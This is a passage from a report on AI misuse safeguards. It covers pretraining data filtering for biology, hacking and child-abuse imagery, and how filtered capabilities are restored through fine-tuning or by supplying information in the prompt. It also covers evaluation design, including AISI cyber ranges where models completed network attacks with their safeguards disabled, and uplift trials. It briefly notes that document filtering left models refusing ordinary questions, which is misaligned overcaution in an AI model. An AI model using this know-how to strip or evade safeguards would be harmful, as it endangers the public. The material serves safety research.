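*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment on filtering text. The researchers worked at EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds and studies open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the training data. They aimed to remove biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a weapon. They tested the models for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that subject experts wrote.

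The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for specialist terms and kept any document with fewer than two. These documents made up about 92% of the pre-training collection. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. This stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

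The team combined these stages in two ways. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a short final phase of training on selected text. The "weak" filter did the same in pre-training but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. In both versions, the crude word search alone determined nearly all of the removals, and it must have discarded a good deal of harmless biology. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with a little text repeated to replace what the filter had removed.

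A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. To correct for this, the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also built a second version in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still above chance.

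The researchers then tested how long the filtered models would lack this knowledge by training them further on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model throughout. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of further training, even when the new text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with weapons. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same text. This is an important advantage because many customers fine-tune models for ordinary reasons and might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

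EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the result as resistance rather than robustness, since enough good data would presumably overcome it. The 300 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the text the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They expected getting suitable data to be harder than running the training, and noted that the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data would stop a lone beginner more readily than a well-funded group with its own experts, so the filter's value depends on the threat model.

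The team tested general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and found no clear loss from filtering. EleutherAI adds that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, while the weak filter gave nearly the same protection without lowering them. Because losing harmless documents affected the models so little, the group concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But scores on broad tests would barely change if a model lost a narrow subject such as livestock vaccines, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that the filter may have effects that standard tests miss.

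They also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This did not convincingly help, and some filtered models scored higher on WMDP-Bio afterwards. The team suspected that exposure to biology vocabulary, even in false text, had helped the models exploit remaining shortcuts in the test. If so, part of any score on such a test reflects familiarity with a subject's vocabulary rather than knowledge of the subject.

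### Information that the user supplies

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact in training if the request includes it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The filter had removed stored facts but left the general ability to read a passage and draw conclusions from it.

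Adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer. This is a good reason to combine the two on a hosted model, where users can't remove the circuit breaking. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the relevant text in the prompt, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both.

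How much this weakness matters depends on what else the model can do. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably add little uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. One co-author has since rejected that argument and concluded that the paper made filtering look too good for open-weight models. By autumn 2026, models were saving people a great deal of effort on long pieces of work, even when those people already had search tools and the relevant skills. A model that can find a document, understand it and act on it can provide uplift even if the document was filtered out of its training data.

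EleutherAI suggests that a developer could host a filtered model and connect it to a specialist library only when a trusted researcher is using it. Other users would get the model without the specialist knowledge, and the developer would not have to train two models. This restriction would not work for an open-weight model, because users can connect any library they like.

### Results from developers

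*Deep Ignorance* used a public test and fairly small models, so results from companies are a valuable check. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on questions about these weapons, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The team found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code and prose.

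This effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the comparison is rough. The unfiltered Anthropic model was only a few points better than guessing, so there was little for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues also picked one filter setting from a range, aiming to preserve useful abilities. They left the effect of further training to future work.

The researchers tried six ways of recognising harmful documents and ranked them on examples that language models had written. A large model given written instructions ranked first. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The real documents probably differed too much from the artificial examples. An auditor therefore can't treat a filter's high score as a substitute for training a model on the filtered data and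 testing it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on scale. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents because an article about something else can contain a few medical sentences. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models within this range.

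If a developer increases parameters and data together, computing power grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 7,000 in computing power therefore means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an ordinary one with 20 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the main series, so the exact factor probably depends on extending a trend line. The exam results still support the overall picture, because the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little in biology and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects.

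Rathi and Radford found that removing whole documents gave less protection against further training than O'Brien's team had reported in *Deep Ignorance*. At the largest size, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. When they removed individual tokens instead, the ratio was 13. *Deep Ignorance* reported an advantage of more than ten times for removing documents. The two studies used different subjects, post-training methods and definitions of recovery, but the gap between their results for document removal is wide enough that a developer shouldn't assume a tenfold advantage.

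Rathi and Radford found that removing a dangerous subject from the training data can make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, as some researchers had worried, but that this depends on the filter. After refusal training, models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. Models with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models probably did well because a model can easily separate unfamiliar material from familiar material. The filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not use this approach to allow one field and refuse another.

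### Skills and tendencies are harder to remove than facts

Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

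The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the general improvement between generations was larger than the filter's effect. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists. A developer should expect a filter like this to delay, rather than prevent, the ability to carry out the company break-in from the start of this report. The comparison doesn't measure how much further training would close the gap.

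Propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests, seem even harder to remove by filtering. O'Brien and colleagues discuss work by Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. Some of the resulting models were easier to push into bad behaviour than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while these tendencies need no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. This fits the results so far, in which filtering worked best against facts, less well against a skill with many harmless uses, and least well against a tendency.

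Developers use the word "filtering" for very different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. These steps are sensible, but they give no basis for forecasting a model's abilities in biology or hacking. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by 2025 and found several mentions of filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect.

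### Removing a concept from an image model

Child-safety organisations advise developers not to train an image model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content, because the model could combine the two. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing the pictures of children would prevent such combinations, which nobody had measured before.

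The paper defines a concept, for the purpose of filtering, as a property that a picture either has or lacks, such as "shows a person under 18". The filtered concept can be just one part of the harmful one. Here the harmful concept combines children and sexual content, and the researchers chose to filter children because an age limit is much easier to define. They also filtered drawings, sculptures and partial views of children, since a model can learn a shape from those too.

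A direct test would be illegal, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with "wearing glasses" replacing the prohibited part. They tested whether a model could still produce this combination after they filtered pictures of children out of its training data. They trained image models from scratch on two public collections, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34 million, with and without the filter, and human raters judged the results.

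Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that removed much more. For a 2022 model, Nichol and colleagues filtered out all pictures of people and afterwards could not get the model to draw anyone. That protects well against direct requests, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people. Removing only pictures of children should keep the model useful.

### What 94% detection leaves behind

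Sorting billions of pictures by hand would cost too much, so developers rely on automatic detection. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods for finding pictures of children, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches of the captions. The best combination found 93.9% of these pictures in a hand-labelled sample, but only 87.3% in a sample from the larger collection.

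If a training set contains 100 million pictures of children, a filter that detects 93.9% of them leaves 6.1 million. The table shows how many remain at different detection rates.

| Share of the pictures detected | Left in the training data, out of 100 million |
|---|---|
| 87.3% (measured on the larger collection) | 12.7 million |
| 93.9% (best measured result) | 6.1 million |
| 99% | 1 million |
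| 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 |

The last row is a useful comparison because the filter left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller of the team's two collections, and models trained on that collection could still draw children. The same number might not be enough for a model to learn this from a huge collection, where the pictures would be much more diluted. But at the detection rate the team achieved, the remaining pictures would make up about 0.6% of the large collection, the same share as in the small one, and there would be over 600 times as many of them.

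The filter also removes many harmless pictures. About 7% of the pictures in the smaller collection showed children, but the filter removed 27% of the total. A larger collection with the same mix and 100 million pictures of children would contain about 1.4 billion pictures. The filter would remove about 385 million of them, including roughly 290 million that show no child. A developer could use a more selective filter, but it would miss more pictures of children.

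### Results for hosted and open-weight models

The filter made the image models worse at the stand-in task. Raters were much less confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and the people in them looked at least six years older on average than in pictures from the unfiltered models. But a user can ask repeatedly, and for the smaller collection, 12 requests were enough for a 95% chance of at least one success, so roughly 23% of single requests worked. For the larger collection, nine were enough. These figures apply to a hosted model with no other safeguards, and Creţu and colleagues describe the protection as limited.

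Users can also alter a model that has open weights. After the researchers did so, the filtered model for the smaller collection needed only one more request than the unfiltered model, and for the larger collection the two models needed the same number. The researchers concluded that filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

Even a perfect filter would not stop someone who has a copy of an image model from teaching it to draw what was filtered out, though it may prevent a hosted model from drawing it. To imitate such a filter, researchers tested a published model on a harmless cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character on request in a limited number of attempts, but after the researchers altered it, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The test was small, with only one character, and one of the researchers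 judged the pictures.

The filter also affected harmless concepts that often appear alongside children. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, but the other did not, probably because its training data still contained many pictures of empty playgrounds. Both drew mothers who looked older, and one drew women as paintings or in other stylised forms more often than its unfiltered counterpart did. A more selective filter fixed some of these effects but introduced others.

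The standard measure of picture quality, which averages over many subjects, showed almost none of this and changed significantly in only two cases. The finding of no harm to unrelated abilities in the text experiments was also based on such averages, so it is weaker than it looks. A developer who wants to know which other abilities a filter harms should test the neighbouring subjects one at a time, such as veterinary medicine or public health for a filter on dangerous biology.

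### Why text and images gave different verdicts

Dangerous biology appears in a small number of technical papers, while children appear in about one picture in fourteen, alongside almost everything else. A filter for children therefore has to catch far more material, and anyone who wants to restore the concept can find examples far more easily.

Some of the disagreement between the two papers also comes from how the researchers measured success. O'Brien's team compared average test scores, while Creţu's team counted how many attempts a user needs for one success. Suppose a filter lowers the success rate of a single request from 70% to 23%. By the first measure, it has removed two thirds of the ability, but by the second, a user needs 12 requests instead of 3 for a 95% chance of success, which would hardly slow anyone down.

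The right measure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Anyone can see whether a picture shows what they asked for, so they can discard the failures. A beginner who gets ten different answers to a technical question about biology usually can't tell which one is correct, and may discover a mistake only after weeks of work. A model that is right a quarter of the time is therefore much less useful for answering biology questions than for making pictures. Hacking is closer to making pictures, because the attacker can run an attack and see whether it works, which is another reason to expect less from a filter on hacking data.

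For open-weight models, the two teams' results are more alike than their conclusions. The filtered text models also improved with further training and performed well when given the missing information. O'Brien's team considered its filter a success because the models had not caught up with the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of further training, while Creţu's team considered its filter a failure because the models had nearly caught up. In both cases the filter removed particular content but left a general ability to learn and use it, and the conclusion depended largely on how much effort it took to put the content back.

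### What larger experiments would have to show

For text, the main uncertainty is whether filtering still works on models hundreds of times larger than those in the research. A training set of 20 trillion tokens is about 36 times as large as the one used for O'Brien's models, so a filter with the same detection rate would miss about 36 times as many dangerous documents if they were equally common. Larger models also learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering might grow with model size up to a point and then shrink, once models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from material that a search tool finds.

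They also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover what the filter had removed. This trend held for every method they compared, though it was steeper for unlearning than for filtering. A convincing study at larger scale would plot how much further training recovery takes against model size, so that a developer could extrapolate to a planned model. A developer can't do this with a result at only one size, like the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

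The tests would also have to resemble misuse more closely. O'Brien's models had no instruction training and answered single multiple-choice questions. Current models plan, search and correct their own mistakes over many hours, and the reinforcement learning that teaches them this may restore some of the ability that filtering weakened. The most informative experiment would compare two finished models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, on long tasks with a search tool. Moonshot's comparison comes closest because it used a large, nearly finished model, but it covers only hacking and gives a single score.

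Lost performance may become a bigger obstacle to filtering for the largest developers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined filters that remove low-quality text when computing power is plentiful and data are scarce. It suggests that as computing power grows, training on all the text may work better than the filters that help small models. The paper is not about safety. But if large models gain from nearly all text, a word search that discards 8% of documents hurts them more than it hurt O'Brien's models, and developers will be tempted to loosen it. More precise filters would help, and one candidate is Rathi and Radford's method of removing single tokens.

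Image researchers would first have to find out how many examples a model needs to learn a concept. If the number is fairly high, a filter could miss some pictures and still prevent direct requests from working. Creţu and colleagues consider this possible, and suggest identifying which pictures of children contribute to the ability, so that detection can concentrate on those. Researchers would also need better stand-ins for the combination that filtering is meant to prevent. A child wearing glasses always has a visible face, and a model's skill at producing that stand-in may differ from its skill at producing the prohibited combination.

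Progress in image models is likely to make the task harder, because developers train them to combine concepts faithfully. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 image models on 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder. The models that followed instructions best also produced harmful combinations most often. One of them, FLUX.1, drew both concepts in 99.35% of cases and avoided the harmful meaning in only 1.57%. Some weaker models looked safer partly because they failed to draw what the user asked for. The team's detectors, trained on known pairs, worked less well on new ones, so a developer can't solve the problem by listing bad combinations in advance.

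Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding standard for both kinds of release. Getting a success from a hosted model should take a very large number of requests, and restoring the ability in an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. The text experiments have not come near the open-weight standard. O'Brien's filtered models still lagged behind after further training equal to about 0.06% of their original training, and nobody has published how much more they would have needed to catch up.

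## Turning a feared misuse into a test

Filtering may weaken a dangerous ability, but the developer still has to measure what the finished model can do. The fear is often first stated in a single sentence, such as "this model could help someone break into a company". To make it measurable, testers write the threat model, find the step where people now fail, choose a proxy task for that step, fix the comparison group, and set the threshold before they see any results.

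### From a fear to a pass mark

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers write a threat model for hacking. They usually start from the worst plausible outcomes, drawing on past attacks and expert advice, then lay out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources.

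Different assumptions about misuse lead to different tests. In January 2026, one of Meta's thresholds was the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows good security practice, such as installing every update. Amazon's threshold was substantial help to a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws. Evaluators need a simulated network that the model attacks alone to test for Meta's threshold, and a trial with people to test for Amazon's. A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

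Next, testers look for the bottleneck, the step where the person in the threat model currently fails. An unskilled intruder may get into one computer but not know how to reach the rest of the network. An experienced criminal group knows how, but may lack the staff to attack fifty companies at once. CSIS recommends also recording which barriers would remain even with the model's help, since someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model would still need centrifuges.

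Testers can pick the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of experts who decide that the hard part of creating a new biological threat is coming up with the idea. A model that fails tests of its ability to come up with ideas might still help with something nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths to get past a bottleneck that neither could get past alone.

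The proxy task should require the same skill as the bottleneck step without doing any harm. It can be a practice network for the break-in, or work with a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use for biology. Most proxies are easier than the real thing in some respects. A laboratory trial gives participants a clear goal, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a proxy can also be harder, for example if participants are not allowed to ask an experienced friend for help or work outside fixed hours.

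Uplift is the difference a model makes to how well people do a task, so testers need a comparison group. That group usually gets the internet without any AI, which was a sensible baseline when few people used language models. For a developer deciding whether to release another model in late 2026, this comparison measures the effect of all AI assistance. A third group using the best model already available would show how much the new model adds.

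Developers also compare models with experts. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on the key task, the developers may conclude that the bottleneck remains. That conclusion assumes that people well below expert level can't cause the harm.

Testers should set the threshold before they see the results, because almost any score can be explained away afterwards. They can do this by preregistering the test, which means filing their outcome measures and planned analysis in advance. The Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a new design only while running it, so a rigid plan can commit them to a mistake. Publishing a dated amendment avoids most of that problem. Choosing the threshold is harder, because many thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition of either.

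### What each kind of test can show

| Kind of test | Cost | Realism | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Expensive to write, cheap to run | Low | The model has the knowledge, if it hadn't seen the answers | The model is probably a poor adviser on the subject |
| Expert red-teaming | Days or weeks of specialists' time | Depends on the expert | At least one skilled person got dangerous help | These people did not get it in the time they had |
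| Automated agent tasks | A few dollars per task | Moderate, with real tools but isolated problems | The model can do that step alone | The model could not do that step with those tools and that budget |
| Simulated network | Tens to hundreds of dollars per run, plus construction | High for the technical work, low for the defence | The model can link many steps without help | The model got stuck, and the record shows where |
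| Trial with people | Millions of dollars and months of work | High for how people use a model | People do better with the model | Any uplift is probably smaller than a limit the trial can calculate |

Laboratory trials and question sets are closer in cost than they look. A researcher who worked on a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million. He estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set on biology research. Developers can rerun a question set on every new model, but it is much less useful for ruling out danger once models outscore experts on it. The trial took four people more than a year, and staffing was a bigger obstacle than money.

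In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model in any way they can think of. They can find dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set. But two teams will try different things, so their results are a poor basis for comparing models.

Automated agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work alone. The security company Irregular ran one such set, FrontierCyber, for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves room to measure better models, but easier sets leave much less. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in a set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

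Question sets and other automated tests can clear a model within days if it is plainly weaker than one already judged safe. If the model is close to a threshold, testers spend up to a couple of weeks testing it on specific bottlenecks. They simulate the whole attack when they can no longer name a step the model would fail.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alert.

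In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models could easily differ this much by chance. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower.

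AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and expected recent models to do better with more. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. AISI reported no complete attack by any of these four models. Its count of completed steps can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

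In both of these networks, AISI had arranged the flaws into a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a harder network with stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

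| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. All twelve runs succeeded, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network under these conditions.

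Those conditions limit what the result means for the company break-in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured capability, not what a member of the public could get from the hosted product. No security team was watching, and a company that has one could well notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended, so it is unclear how well it would have done with the planned access.

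GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network was too hard for a strong earlier model. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for hacking. If the threat is an unskilled person attacking a well-kept company, the result removes most of the doubt about whether a model could do the technical work inside the network. The attacker would still have to get in, avoid defenders and get past the developer's safeguards. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would test whether a model can avoid defenders.

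### Novices with and without language models

Much of the work in biology is physical and a person has to do it, so the most direct test is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without language models, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Two studies of novices came out in February 2026 with results that look very different.

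*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work done on a computer. Participants spent up to 13 hours on a problem, drawn from eight sets of questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use several leading models of mid-2025. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them.

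Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The study was small and only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned most of them a single task. A few participants found some of the public questions online. On one long virology task the models gave no advantage, possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper. A tester who supplies missing information in a proxy task may therefore remove the bottleneck the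 model would have helped with.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

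The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks formed the core of the proxy: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant effect on its main measure.

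Other measures were more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons and is weaker evidence than the main result. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

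The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier step, so these are not 21 independent results. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is a reasonable summary but not a test they had committed to in advance.

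The two studies are compatible because one measured answers and the other physical results. A third study, which AISI reported in 2025 and CSIS describes, lies between them. In it, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. The three studies suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a good deal with knowledge and planning, and much less with carrying out the plan.

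### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and a developer wants to know whether a model raises this to 20%. The size of the trial depends on two kinds of error. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the trial. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

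n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by luck from person to person. For this trial:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² = 196

The developer therefore needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all. The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 people in each group.

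With 75 people in each group, the trial would detect a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% only about 40% of the time. With five in each group, the result would be significant only if at least four people with the model succeeded and nobody without it did. If the true success rate with the model were 20%, that would happen in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and that many had ten participants or fewer.

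A null result in a small trial means that the trial detected no uplift and that effects above the top of its confidence interval are unlikely. It doesn't show that the model gives no uplift. For a safety decision, the top of the interval matters more than whether the result is statistically significant.

Active Site's trial was large for its field, but it too had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The core tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%.

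The top of the confidence interval, a ratio of 2.62, corresponds to a success rate of about 17% if the internet group's 6.6% is the true baseline. A developer who had preset a threshold of a 15-percentage-point rise could reasonably treat the result as below it. With a threshold of five points, the same trial would have been inconclusive.

The baseline is one of the trial's most useful results because it helps planners design the next trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. Planners can now choose an easier task, allow more time or recruit more people. They can also make partial progress the main measure. More people reach the intermediate steps than finish, so the trial can detect smaller differences.

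### When models reach the top of a question set

A question set is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People draw opposite conclusions from scores like this.

One argument that such scores overstate danger is that experts write the questions in technical language and include the details needed to answer them, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Hong and colleagues found that models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than participants without them, but were no more likely to request the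 right ones.

Some of the skill is also hard to put into text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows what careful handling or a healthy culture looks like. Even on computer-based tasks, users didn't benefit from much of what the models could do. Zhang and colleagues found that on one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A model's score can also be inflated by questions it saw in training.

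Saturated tests may understate danger because once a model answers nearly everything, its score can't show how much further its ability goes. In May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, even though AISI limited their tokens. Those tasks could hardly have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from Astra, but on Zero Energy one failed every attempt and the other always succeeded.

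Most question sets also allow only one answer, whereas a real user can work for hours, compare several models and go back over mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from this and other sets online, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Trials can also understate danger, because they measure how well ordinary participants use a model. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A more practised user, or a tester working hard to draw out the model's best performance, might get more from it.

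The user's expertise matters most. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong sequence and discard it, so the errors that held back Active Site's novices would delay an expert much less. The trial therefore provides little evidence about misuse by experts. Its co-author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

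On this evidence, saturated biology questions overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in a laboratory. For hacking, question sets are more likely to understate what a model can do, because it can carry out the whole attack itself. A developer should therefore check whether anything in the threat model still depends on a person's hands or judgement. If so, a high score on a question set is a reason to run a trial. Otherwise, the developer should move straight to harder automated tests.

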